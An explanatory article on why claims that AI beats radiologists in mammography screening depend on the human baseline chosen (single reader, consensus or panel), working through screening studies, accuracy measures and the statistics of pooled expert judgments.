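# Why a model's advantage over experts depends on the baseline it is compared with

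## What does it mean to say that a model beats experts?

Researchers compare an AI system with human experts by giving both the same cases, scoring their answers against the correct ones, and subtracting one score from the other. The cases may be X-ray images, exam questions or software to repair. The same model can score above one group of experts and below another on the same cases, because the human score depends on who the experts were and how they worked. For example, a radiologist reading alone makes different mistakes from two radiologists who take their disagreements to a third.

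When a model is compared with experts, the human performance is the *human baseline*, and the model's score minus the baseline score is the model's *advantage*. Much of the evidence on how the advantage depends on the baseline comes from breast-cancer screening. In many countries two specialists examine every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), so the archives record a first opinion, a second opinion and a final joint decision for each woman. Researchers can run a model on the old images and compare its performance with each of the three.

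### The parts of a comparison

Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, an announcement from 2026, has the usual form of such a claim in its title, with a model on one side and a profession on the other. The study behind it was a good deal more specific. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had to settle five things before they could compare anything:

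- The model at a threshold. Google's mammography system, version 1.2, gives each examination a score, and the *threshold* is the score above which a case counts as positive. The team chose a separate threshold for each screening service.
- The human baseline. For the main comparison this was the first specialist to read each woman's images. The second reader and the final joint decision served as further baselines.
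- The cases: 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five screening services of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), most of whom attended in 2015 or 2016.
- The *reference standard*, which is the rule that settles what the right answer was. Here a woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the screening visit.
- The measure, in this case sensitivity and specificity, which the next part defines.

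With all five in place, the advantage is a simple difference:

advantage = score of the model at its threshold − score of the human baseline,

where both scores use the same measure, cases and reference standard. Now keep everything fixed except the baseline, and swap a weaker group of experts for a stronger one. The advantage falls by exactly the gap between the two groups. The model's score cancels out of that change, so the advantage can shrink or turn negative while the model stays the same.

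### The measures, in an invented example

Suppose 1,000 people are tested for a disease and 100 of them have it. The model finds 80, one expert working alone finds 75, and a panel of experts finds 85. Each also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy people.

| | Disease found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | Positive predictive value | Model's advantage in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
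| Model | 80 | 45 | 80% | 95% | 12.5% | 64.0% | |
| One expert | 75 | 45 | 75% | 95% | 12.0% | 62.5% | +5 points |
| Panel | 85 | 45 | 85% | 95% | 13.0% | 65.4% | −5 points |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, or true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives. Specificity is 855 out of 900 in every row. The *recall rate* is the share of all screened people whom the service calls back for further tests, whether or not they have the disease. *Positive predictive value* is the share of people called back who have the disease, which is 80 out of 125 for the model.

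"AI beats expert" and "experts beat AI" would both be accurate headlines for this table.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same model is given 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, it still finds 80 of them, but it also raises false alarms for 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495. Its positive predictive value drops from 64% to about 14%. Real screening looks more like this second case. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) studied 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark, and only 0.8% came from women whose cancer was found at that screening or before the next one.

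A specialist in a screening service answers yes or no, but a model usually produces a number, so the comparison also depends on the threshold used to turn that number into a yes or no. Elhakim and colleagues tested Transpara, a commercial system that scores each examination from 0 to 10 but has no built-in cut-off for recalling a woman. They had to choose one before comparing the system with human readers. They tried about 9.57, where the system's sensitivity equalled the first reader's, and about 9.71, where its specificity did.

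Lowering a model's threshold makes it find more disease but also raise more false alarms. In the invented example, the model might find 88 cases at a lower threshold and raise 90 false alarms. Its sensitivity would then be three points higher than the panel's and its specificity five points lower, so which performed better would depend on how many false alarms one extra detected case is worth.

The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows this trade-off. For every possible threshold, it plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the share of healthy people who get a false alarm (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The *area under the curve* summarizes it as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

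A reader who only answers yes or no appears as a single point on the same chart. If that point lies below the model's curve, the model has a threshold at which it finds more disease than the reader without raising more false alarms. This comparison is usually more informative than the area under the curve, which also includes performance at thresholds no screening service would use, such as one that recalls half of all women.

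### Superior and noninferior

The five-point gap in sensitivity in the example is a difference of five people, which chance could easily produce. If the model and the single expert both found 70 cases, the model found another 10 that the expert missed, and the expert found another 5 that the model missed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage runs from roughly −2.5 to +12.5 points.

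Researchers call a model *superior* if the whole interval lies above zero, and *noninferior* if the whole interval lies above a negative margin they fixed in advance, such as −5 points. On these figures the model is noninferior to the expert, but the data do not show that it is superior. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about +2.6 to +7.4, and the model would pass both tests. Against the panel, with the overlap reversed, the interval runs from −12.5 to +2.5, so the model fails the noninferiority test, although the data do not firmly show that it is worse.

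Kelly and colleagues set a noninferiority margin of five percentage points before the study began and planned to test for superiority only where the model had first been shown to be noninferior. The model's specificity was slightly lower than the first readers' but still noninferior. A noninferior model can be measurably worse, as long as the difference is smaller than the margin.

The practical effect of a margin depends on the measure, though. Because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy, a five-point drop in specificity would mean almost 50 extra false alarms for every 1,000 women. The first readers in the study recalled about 55 women per 1,000, so a model could nearly double recalls and stay within the margin. Google's system came nowhere near that limit. Kelly and colleagues describe their margin as stringent by the standards of earlier breast-screening research, which is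 a reason to look at the actual difference whenever a study reports that a model is noninferior. They also warn that specificity can hide differences that matter to patients.

### How screening programmes read mammograms

The lone expert and the panel both have counterparts in real screening. In *single reading*, one specialist examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman. This is standard in the United States, where the radiologist may also have software that helps with detection, according to *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025). In *double reading*, two specialists examine the same images and a further step settles the decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023) describes the European standard as two readers, with a third for disagreements. Japan also recommends double reading, according to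 *Rethinking screening mammography in Japan* (2023).

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) recommend double reading over single reading only conditionally, mainly because nearly all the underlying studies used film mammograms, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital ones.

The further step matters because two readers sometimes disagree. A programme could recall every woman whom either reader flags, but the European Commission points out that this necessarily lowers specificity. So most programmes either use *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a panel decides, or have the two readers discuss the case until they agree. The *consensus decision* is the final result of double reading, after any arbitration.

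Programmes differ a lot in the details:

- In the Danish region that Elhakim and colleagues studied, two radiologists read independently, neither seeing the other's opinion. If they disagreed, the case went to the most experienced screening radiologist, who could see both opinions and had sometimes been the second reader of the same images.
- In Germany a single suspicious reading is enough to trigger a conference of the two readers and a head radiologist. The programme recalls the woman if the suspicion survives the discussion, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes.
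- The UK requires two human readers but leaves much of the rest to local services. Of the five services in the study by Kelly and colleagues, three sent only disagreements to arbitration, and two sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

Those differences change what the human scores mean. In a service where the second reader can look at the first reader's opinion, only the first reader's score is certain to measure one person working alone. The "radiologists" in a headline may also include radiographers, who are not radiologists but read screening images in some British services.

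The UK is now testing AI against its own two-reader system in the EDITH trial, which opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The trial plans to enroll nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to 张 (2026), *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the trial's entry in the public register ISRCTN, lists among its aims comparing the cost of the current pathway with that of two alternatives: AI in place of the second reader, and AI that sorts cases before people read them.

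### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People call a model superhuman when it beats any one of three baselines, which are a typical expert, the best expert, and the best human arrangement, meaning the best result people can get by working together in any way. The choice of baseline matters a great deal in medicine and most other expert work, but it hardly matters in chess, because the top programs are so far ahead of the world champion that they beat all three.

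The three meanings run from weakest to strongest. One expert working alone counts as an arrangement, so a model that beats every arrangement must beat the best expert, and a model that beats the best expert must beat the typical one. The reverse implications don't hold. The model in the invented example finds 80 cases. It is superhuman by the weakest meaning if the expert who found 75 is typical, but not by the strongest, because the panel found 85. Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader for their main comparison because they thought it most fairly represented a typical human reader, so that comparison mostly tests the weakest meaning.

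Showing that a model beats the best expert is hard, because the top score in a group partly reflects luck. Suppose twenty experts each have a three-in-four chance of finding any given case of the disease, independently of the others. On 100 cases, their scores would vary by chance, and the top scorer would find about 83 on average. The model with 80 would then lose to the top scorer, even though each expert's expected score is only 75. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best expert on one set of cases and comparing that expert with the model on another.

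The best human arrangement is hard to identify because there is no complete list of arrangements to test. In screening, the strongest baseline on record is usually the consensus decision, which depends on which two readers were on duty and what rule the service used for arbitration. Choosing better pairs might produce a stronger baseline. *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (2024) explores this possibility with a statistical model of individual readers, built from Swedish, English and Norwegian screening records, that can simulate every possible pairing, including pairs who never read together.

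## Does a model that beats one radiologist also beat two?

So far, models that beat one radiologist have usually not beaten two. Between 2020 and 2024, several systems matched or beat the first radiologist to read a set of mammograms, but none of the large studies from those years showed a system doing better than the consensus decision on the same women. The clearest exception came in March 2026, when Google's system found more cancers than the consensus decisions of five British screening services, but also raised many more false alarms.

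### The 2020 claim

The best-known claim that AI outperforms radiologists comes from *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020), whose abstract describes a system "capable of surpassing human experts in breast cancer prediction". It was an earlier version of the Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested six years later. McKinney and colleagues ran it on old mammograms from an American centre, where one radiologist had read each case, and from Britain, where two readers had.

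The system's specificity was 5.7 percentage points higher than the American radiologists', and its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher. Its specificity was 1.2 points higher than the British first readers', and its sensitivity was noninferior to theirs. It did not outperform the British readers' consensus.

The "human experts" in the abstract were therefore people working alone, as were the six radiologists who each read a set of cases in a separate experiment. The paper shows no lead for the model over the two-reader arrangement that British women get.

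The model's large lead over the American readers is also partly due to a low baseline. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, found that these readers did worse than radiologists usually do in American or European practice. They found 48% of the cancers and wrongly flagged about 19% of the healthy women, compared with about 11% in typical American screening. Freeman and colleagues could not tell whether the readers were weaker than usual or the cases harder, but the sample was unusual in that 22% of its 3,097 women had cancer.

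The British data show the effect of the baseline much more cleanly than a comparison of the American and British leads. Within the British data, the women and the model stay the same, and the model's lead over a single reader disappears when the baseline is a group's decision. Between the two countries, the patients, readers and equipment all differ, so comparing the leads cannot show how much the baseline matters.

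Kelly and colleagues, who call the 2020 system their own earlier work, now say more modestly that it performed at least as well as British and American radiologists.

### Thirty-six systems, mostly on one set of women

In their review, Freeman and colleagues found three studies that compared AI systems with the decisions radiologists had originally made at work. The studies included 79,910 women, of whom 1,878 had cancer. Of the 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists.

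Thirty-one of the 36 systems were entrants in the DREAM challenge, a competition that tested its entries on the mammograms of 68,008 Swedish women. Another was an ensemble, which combined the scores of the eight best entrants. The remaining four were Google's system and three commercial systems, which the researchers did not name. In the data that the review used, Google's system was never compared with a consensus, because a single American radiologist had read each image. So at most 35 systems did worse than a consensus, and those comparisons used two overlapping groups of Swedish women.

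Still, the best entrant in the competition did worse than the first reader, and it lost to the consensus by a wider margin. When the organisers set its threshold so that it found as many cancers as the first reader (77.1%), it cleared 88% of the healthy women, while the first reader cleared 96.7%. When they set the threshold to match the consensus, which had found 83.9% of the cancers, the entrant cleared 81.2% of the healthy women and the consensus 98.5%. For every 1,000 healthy women, the second comparison means about 188 false alarms from the system and 15 from the radiologists.

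The model's deficit in specificity grew from 8.7 points to 17.3. Only 1.8 points of that growth came from the consensus clearing more healthy women than the first reader had. The other 6.8 came from the model, which had to flag many more women to find as many cancers as two radiologists with arbitration. When matching a stronger baseline also requires changing the model's threshold, its advantage can fall by much more than the difference between the two human scores.

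The ensemble did better, with a specificity of 92.5% at the first reader's sensitivity. That was still 4.2 points below the first reader's specificity, even though the organisers tested the ensemble on the same data they had used to pick its eight members.

The best of the three commercial systems found more cancers than either the first or second readers, but fewer than the two readers' consensus. In 2020 Salim and colleagues tested the systems on 8,805 women from the same Swedish programme, 739 of whom had cancer. They set each system's threshold so that it cleared the same share of healthy women as the first readers. According to Freeman and colleagues, the best system found 605 of the cancers, compared with 572 for the first readers, 592 for the second readers and 628 for the consensus. Its sensitivity was therefore 4.5 percentage points higher than the first readers', 1.8 points higher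 than the second readers' and 3.1 points lower than the consensus.

The last two differences could be due to chance (p = 0.40 and p = 0.11), so the cancer detection rates alone don't show whether the system was worse than the consensus. But the consensus also cleared 98.5% of the healthy women, compared with 96.6% for the system, so it did better on both measures. The other two commercial systems each found about 67% of the cancers, roughly ten percentage points below the first reader.

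Freeman and colleagues' review includes results from a then-unpublished study by Sharma and colleagues of 275,900 British and Hungarian mammograms. The study's system found more cancers than the first reader but raised more false alarms, and it was less accurate than the readers' consensus.

Freeman and colleagues knew that their conclusions clashed with the publicity around AI screening. They said this was because they had insisted on comparing systems with radiologists at work and had left out simulations of people and AI working together, which had often supplied the headline numbers. They also warned that the systems change so fast that a test may be out of date by the time it is published, so the count of 34 out of 36 is best read as a description of the software of its day.

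### A wide gap in Denmark, a near draw in Stockholm

The Danish study by Elhakim and colleagues avoids two weaknesses of the earlier work by using a named commercial product, Transpara 1.7.0, and by including all screening examinations in one region over four years, except about 5% with missing or unsuitable data. Twenty-two radiologists did the original reading, and the second reader was usually a senior one. Doctors diagnosed 2,041 cancers within 24 months of screening.

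With the threshold set to match the first reader's specificity, the three results were:

| | Cancers found (of 2,041) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | 1,197 | 58.6% | 97.8% |
| First reader | 1,301 | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| Consensus | 1,509 | 73.9% | 97.9% |

The system missed 104 more cancers than the first reader and 312 more than the consensus, so its deficit in sensitivity triples, from 5.1 points to 15.3. The specificities are almost identical, so there is no trade-off between sensitivity and specificity to weigh, which makes this the most straightforward of the comparisons with a consensus. Elhakim and colleagues ran a statistical test only for the difference from the first reader, and they report the consensus as the baseline for another part of their study. But the women are the same, and the gap is far too large to be chance.

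At the lower threshold, which matched the first reader's sensitivity, the system recalled 3,369 (48%) more women than the first reader did. Its sensitivity was still ten percentage points below that of the consensus.

A system can perform much worse than two radiologists together and still be able to replace one of them. Elhakim and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing the first reader with Transpara while keeping the second reader and the arbitrator. At the higher threshold, this combination found 74.6% of the cancers, statistically indistinguishable from the 73.9% found by the all-human process. The estimate involves some guesswork because the system and the second reader sometimes disagreed about cases that had never gone to arbitration. For those cases, the researchers simulated an arbitrator with about the same accuracy as the real one.

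In the Australian study *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) started from the premise that AI readers compare well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems of countries such as Australia, Sweden and the UK. They concluded that screening programmes would need people and AI to work together, and used a large archive of mammograms to simulate ways of combining the two. Because the study started from this gap, it is better evidence of what researchers in the field believed by 2024 than of how large the gap was.

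One Swedish result fits the pattern less well. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) report a prospective study in which an AI system read mammograms as women came in for screening, and two radiologists read the same images as usual. The AI alone found 246 cancers and the two radiologists found 250, a difference well within the study's noninferiority margin of 15% of the radiologists' total.

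The "AI alone" result in Stockholm still depended on people. If the system or either radiologist flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her, so the 246 cancers are those that the system flagged and people then agreed to investigate. This follow-up also helped the system, because when it was the only one to flag a cancer, doctors could find that cancer straight away. In the Danish archive, nobody had followed up the system's flags, so a cancer that it alone had flagged counted in its favour only if the disease came to light by other means within two years. The two studies also used different products and thresholds, so the near draw in Stockholm does not correct the Danish figures.

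### Google's system against five British services

Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women at random from each of five services, and replaced any whose images had been used to train or test the system. In the main comparison, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first readers. Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the readers. These sensitivities are lower than the Danish ones mainly because the longer follow-up added many cancers that no reader had flagged at the time.

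Unlike its predecessor, this version also had higher sensitivity than the second readers and the consensus, and its specificity was noninferior to both. The system found 54% of invasive cancers (those that have spread into the surrounding breast tissue), compared with 43% for the first readers, 46% for the second readers and 46% for the consensus. Its lead was 11 points over the first readers and 8 points over the consensus.

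The figures for all cancers are calculated from the screening services' own rates. Their final decisions detected 8.03 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 931 of the 2,001 cancers, which is a sensitivity of 46.5%. The same calculation reproduces the published sensitivities of the system and the first readers. The services recalled 4.0% of women, which implies a specificity of about 96.7%.

| | Cancers found (of 2,001) | False alarms (of 113,972 healthy women) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
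|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 1,082 | about 6,500 | 54.1% | 94.3% |
| First reader | 874 | about 5,500 | 43.7% | 95.2% |
| Consensus | about 931 | about 3,700 | 46.5% | 96.7% |

Compared with the first readers, the system found 208 more cancers and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer. Compared with the consensus, it found about 151 more cancers and raised about 2,800 more false alarms, or roughly 18 for each extra cancer. Switching the baseline from the first readers to the consensus cuts the system's lead in cancers found by only about a quarter, but it almost quadruples the number of false alarms per extra cancer.

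The system's specificity was about 2.4 points below the consensus, well inside the five-point margin, yet it raised about three quarters more false alarms. Some programmes might accept the extra false alarms in order to find cancers up to three years earlier, though programmes with few staff for follow-up tests might not.

Among the 16,104 women attending for the first time, the system had the highest detection rate and the lowest recall rate. It recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first readers and 8.5% for the consensus. Chance could explain its small lead in detection over the first readers (10.0 cancers per 1,000 women against 9.2), but the drop in recalls was large. A likely reason is that readers normally compare a woman's new images with her old ones, and at a first visit there are none, whereas the system only ever uses the four new images. Among women who had attended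 before, about 86% of the total, the system had both the highest detection rate and the highest recall rate.

The study's ISRCTN entry lists all three human baselines under the primary outcome, but the published paper treats only the comparison with the first reader as primary. The comparison with the consensus is therefore secondary, and Kelly and colleagues did not adjust it or the other secondary result for multiple testing. This probably matters little for the finding itself, since the p-values were all below 0.001. It matters more for how people cite the study, because the abstract gives figures only for the primary comparison, whose human baseline was the weakest of the three at finding cancers. The trade magazine Digital Health left out the baseline and headlined its report *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*.

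### Why the lead survived this time

Kelly and colleagues' result differs from those of earlier large studies, which all put AI behind the consensus or, at best, level with it. Better software may well explain part of the difference, but these studies cannot show how much, because each tested different systems on different women. Two choices in the British study also favoured the system on sensitivity. The long follow-up gave it credit for cancers that the services had missed, and the team set the thresholds to favour finding cancers over avoiding false alarms. When the team afterwards tried thresholds that matched human specificity, they described the system's detection rates only as "competitive".

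The human baselines also differed. Each row below shows, in percentage points, how much the consensus improved on the first reader, along with the system's advantage over the first reader and over the consensus.

| Study | Consensus minus first reader: sensitivity | Consensus minus first reader: specificity | AI minus first reader | AI minus consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM challenge, best entrant | +6.8 | +1.8 | −8.7 (specificity) | −17.3 (specificity) |
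| Salim and colleagues, best system | +7.6 | +1.9 | +4.5 (sensitivity) | −3.1 (sensitivity) |
| Elhakim and colleagues | +10.2 | +0.1 | −5.1 (sensitivity) | −15.3 (sensitivity) |
| Kelly and colleagues | about +2.8 | about +1.5 | +10.4 (sensitivity) | about +7.6 (sensitivity) |

In Denmark, the second reader and the arbitrator raised the number of cancers detected by more than 200 and left the number of false alarms almost unchanged. In the British services, they raised detections by fewer than 60 but removed about 1,800 false alarms, a third of the first readers' total. Comparing sensitivity alone therefore leaves out the main benefit of the British consensus. If that consensus had been ten points more sensitive than the first reader, as it was in Denmark, Google's system would have roughly matched its sensitivity.

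Although the system beat the consensus in a standalone test, it did not improve results much once it joined a team. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the study by Kelly and colleagues, compared two complete teams on 45,602 women from two London services. One team was the two original human readers, and in the other Google's system replaced the second reader. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it under each service's own rules.

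If every woman flagged by either member of a team had counted as a recall, the team with AI would have found 65.4% of the cancers and the human team 55.7%. After arbitration, the team with AI found 49.2% and the human team 48.0%, with specificities of 96.8% and 96.5%. The lead had shrunk from almost ten points to 1.2 (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The team with AI was noninferior and needed far less of the readers' time, but Warren and colleagues could not show that it found more cancers. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own summary of the two studies, likewise describes the AI as superior in individual reads and noninferior in the full double-reading process.

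The system lost most of its advantage in arbitration, where the specialists overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. In 80 of those cases, the cancer was found only later, either between screenings or at the next one.

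## Why does a group of experts score differently from one expert?

A group's score depends on how it turns several opinions into one decision and on how often its members make the same mistakes. A second radiologist may see a tumour that the first overlooked, but adding radiologists helps much less when the tumour is hard for anyone to see.

### Two readers, three rules

Suppose two equally good radiologists each find a share *s* of the cancers and wrongly flag a share *f* of the healthy women. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one reader's miss carries no information about whether the other will miss the same cancer. A service can combine their opinions in three ways:

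- **Recall if either says so.** The pair misses a cancer only when both miss it, so sensitivity rises to 1 − (1 − *s*)². It clears a healthy woman only when both clear her, so specificity falls to (1 − *f*)².
- **Recall only if both say so.** Sensitivity falls to *s*², and specificity rises to 1 − *f*².
- **Arbitration.** The readers agree on a cancer with probability *s*² and disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If a third, equally good reader settles the disagreements independently, sensitivity is *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × *s*, or 3*s*² − 2*s*³. The same formula with *f* in place of *s* gives the false alarms. It is also the formula for a majority vote of three.

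The Danish first readers had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. Putting those figures into the formulas gives:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| Recall if either says so | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| Recall only if both say so | 40.6% | 99.95% |
| Arbitration | 70.0% | 99.9% |
| Actual Danish consensus | 73.9% | 97.9% |

The first two rules each reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, much as moving a model's threshold does. Arbitration reduces both kinds, because a mistake by one reader stands only if the arbitrator makes it too.

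This works only where most readers would get the case right. If each reader has a 30% chance of seeing a subtle type of cancer, arbitration finds only 22% of those cancers.

### Why the Danish consensus looks different

The Danish consensus found about four percentage points more of the cancers than the formula predicts, but cleared two points fewer of the healthy women. Because of that two-point difference, the real process produced about 5,350 false alarms over the four years, compared with the roughly 370 the formula predicts.

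Shared errors can explain most of the missing specificity. If the two readers had these scores but made their errors independently, they would have disagreed about recall in roughly 11,900 examinations. In the counts that Elhakim and colleagues published, they disagreed in only 7,008.

Some healthy women have images that would worry almost any radiologist. Suppose that 5% of healthy women have such images, that each reader flags 44% of them, and that nobody flags any other healthy woman. Each reader's specificity is still 97.8%, but arbitration raises it only to 97.9% instead of 99.9%, and the predicted number of disagreements drops to about 7,200. The 5% is an assumption picked to fit, but the example illustrates that shared errors could cancel almost all of the expected gain.

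The extra sensitivity probably comes more from who the readers were. In the formula, the arbitrator recalls 63.7% of the disputed cancers. Raising that share to 72% would bring the calculated sensitivity up to the actual 73.9%. A share that high is plausible because the arbitrators, and usually the second readers, were senior radiologists.

The arbitrators also leaned towards recall. They agreed with the second reader in 61% of arbitrations and with the first in 44%. The shares overlap because the readers agreed about recall in a few hundred cases but differed on something else, such as a biopsy. Each time the arbitrators sided with the second reader against the first, they either added a woman to the first reader's recalls or removed one. The final number of recalls was almost the same as the first reader's, so the additions and removals must have roughly balanced, at about 2,000 each.

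That means the arbitrators recalled more than a quarter of the women in disputed cases, while the independent arbitrator in the formula would recall about 7%. The gap is partly due to shared errors, since an image that has worried one radiologist is more likely to worry another. Seeing the earlier opinions, sometimes including their own, may also have swayed the arbitrators.

Finally, the reference standard favours the consensus over the first reader, just as it favoured the consensus over the AI system. This is because doctors are more likely to find a cancer in a woman who has follow-up tests, as Freeman and colleagues explain. The consensus automatically gets credit for all 1,479 cancers found at screening. Elhakim and colleagues think this probably made the radiologists look more accurate than they were.

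*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of two of the rules on 106,093 Dutch examinations read by eight radiologists. A single reader had a sensitivity of 63.9%, almost the same as in Denmark. Discussing disagreements between two readers raised it to 68.6%, and recalling every woman whom either of them flagged would have raised it to 68.8%. If the two readers' errors had been independent, recalling all those women would have raised it to 87%.

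The Dutch second readers could see the first reader's opinion, although they tried to decide before looking. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the first reader's influence rather than from cases that both found difficult. The pairing also mattered, as two specialist breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader had caught.

### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

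A standard formula turns the overlap between experts into an *effective number of independent experts*. Suppose *n* experts each give an estimate with variance σ², and any two of their estimates have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

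Fifteen experts count as 15 if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. In between, however many experts join, the effective number of independent experts can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size counts as fewer than two independent experts.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, applied the formula to people who run website experiments, which show two versions of a page to different visitors and record which does better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience looked at screenshots from 50 past experiments and predicted the winners. The correlation between their answers was 0.54, so the panel was equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8 independent experts. A panel of 1,000 with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.9.

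On average the practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 cases out of 50, so the vote did no better than one person. Correlation isn't needed to explain that failure. Individually the practitioners did no better than a coin toss, and a vote cannot extract knowledge that nobody has, even from 15 independent people. (Fifteen independent experts who were each right 60% of the time would reach 79% by majority vote.)

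The practitioners agreed with one another much more than with the results, which suggests that they share beliefs. Dooskin attributes this to folk wisdom about what makes a good web page. The paper comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of the same experiments and so benefits if human experts look weak. The test was also small, with only 50 questions.

Pooling works much better when the individuals have some skill. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used the answers of 101 American radiologists who had each judged mammograms from the same set of 182. They drew random groups and combined the members' votes without discussion. On average, one radiologist found 76.2% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 33.6% of the healthy women. The researchers used half of the cases to tune how many votes a group needed to recall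 a woman. When they tuned this number to find more cancers, groups of five found 86.1% of them with about the same rate of false alarms as one radiologist. When they tuned it to reduce false alarms, the groups wrongly flagged 22.6% of the healthy women and found about as many cancers as one radiologist.

Five independent readers voting by simple majority would have achieved both gains at once, with a sensitivity of about 91% and a false alarm rate of about 21%. Real radiologists therefore get much, but far from all, of the theoretical benefit. The gains levelled off at around nine readers. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* found that pooling can also improve both sensitivity and specificity for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine.

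### The average expert, the median expert and the best

A study that compares a model with individual experts still has to choose which expert to use as the baseline. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) had 28 Spanish radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and averaged 84%. Specificity ranged from 34% to 85% and averaged 64%. A model with 75% specificity would score 11 points above the average reader but 10 points below the reader with the highest specificity.

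The average also depends on whom the researchers invite. Seven of the 28 did not read mammograms routinely. Without them, average specificity rises from 64% to 66%, while sensitivity hardly changes.

A few very low scores can pull a group's average below its median. If five experts score 90, 85, 84, 82 and 40, their average is about 76 and their median is 84. A model that scores 80 beats their average but loses to four of the five.

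Averaging can also understate experts' skill when some are more cautious than others. Say two equally skilled radiologists are on the same ROC curve, but one finds 70% of cancers with a 10% false-alarm rate and the other finds 90% with a 30% rate. On average, they find 80% of cancers with a 20% false-alarm rate. Because ROC curves bow upwards, this average lies below the curve. Under the usual assumption that readers' judgments follow bell curves, a reader with the same skill would find about 83% of cancers at a 20% false-alarm rate. A model no better than either radiologist would therefore appear to beat their average by about three percentage points.

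The gap between a typical expert and the best one can be wide enough for a model to fall between them. A 2019 study in *JNCI*, which Ridley reported for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, tested an early version of the Transpara software on nine sets of mammograms that 101 radiologists had already read. The software's area under the curve was 0.84, compared with an average of 0.814 for the radiologists. It beat 62 of the 101, so it was also ahead of the median radiologist, but it did worse than the best radiologists in all nine sets.

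Part of those radiologists' lead may be luck, as it was for the top scorer among the twenty equally good experts in the earlier example. The variation in experts' scores is the sum of real differences in skill and chance differences on the particular cases. A top scorer's expected result on new cases is roughly

average + (variance due to skill / total variance) × (top score − average).

Chance can produce much of the spread between readers when the test set is small. The Spanish set had only 30 cancers, so 28 equally good readers would have spread over about 27 points of sensitivity by chance, and the actual spread was 34 points. Specificity was measured on 170 healthy women, so chance would have produced a spread of about 15 points, but the actual spread was 51.

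By this rough estimate, the reader who found 97% of the cancers would find only about 89% in a new set, while the reader with 85% specificity would still have about 83%. So most of the lead in sensitivity was luck, and most of the lead in specificity was real, although it may partly reflect a stricter threshold rather than greater skill. Readers who found more cancers often raised more false alarms, so the best radiologist on one measure may not be the best on the other.

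A group can do better than its best member. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, groups of radiologists beat their best member on average under each of three voting rules. This depends on the members having similar skill. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70%, a majority vote is right only 87% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

The strongest human baseline also need not include the most specialised people. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that the pooled diagnoses of several nonspecialists were more accurate than those of single specialists working on cases in their own field.

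### Models can be pooled too

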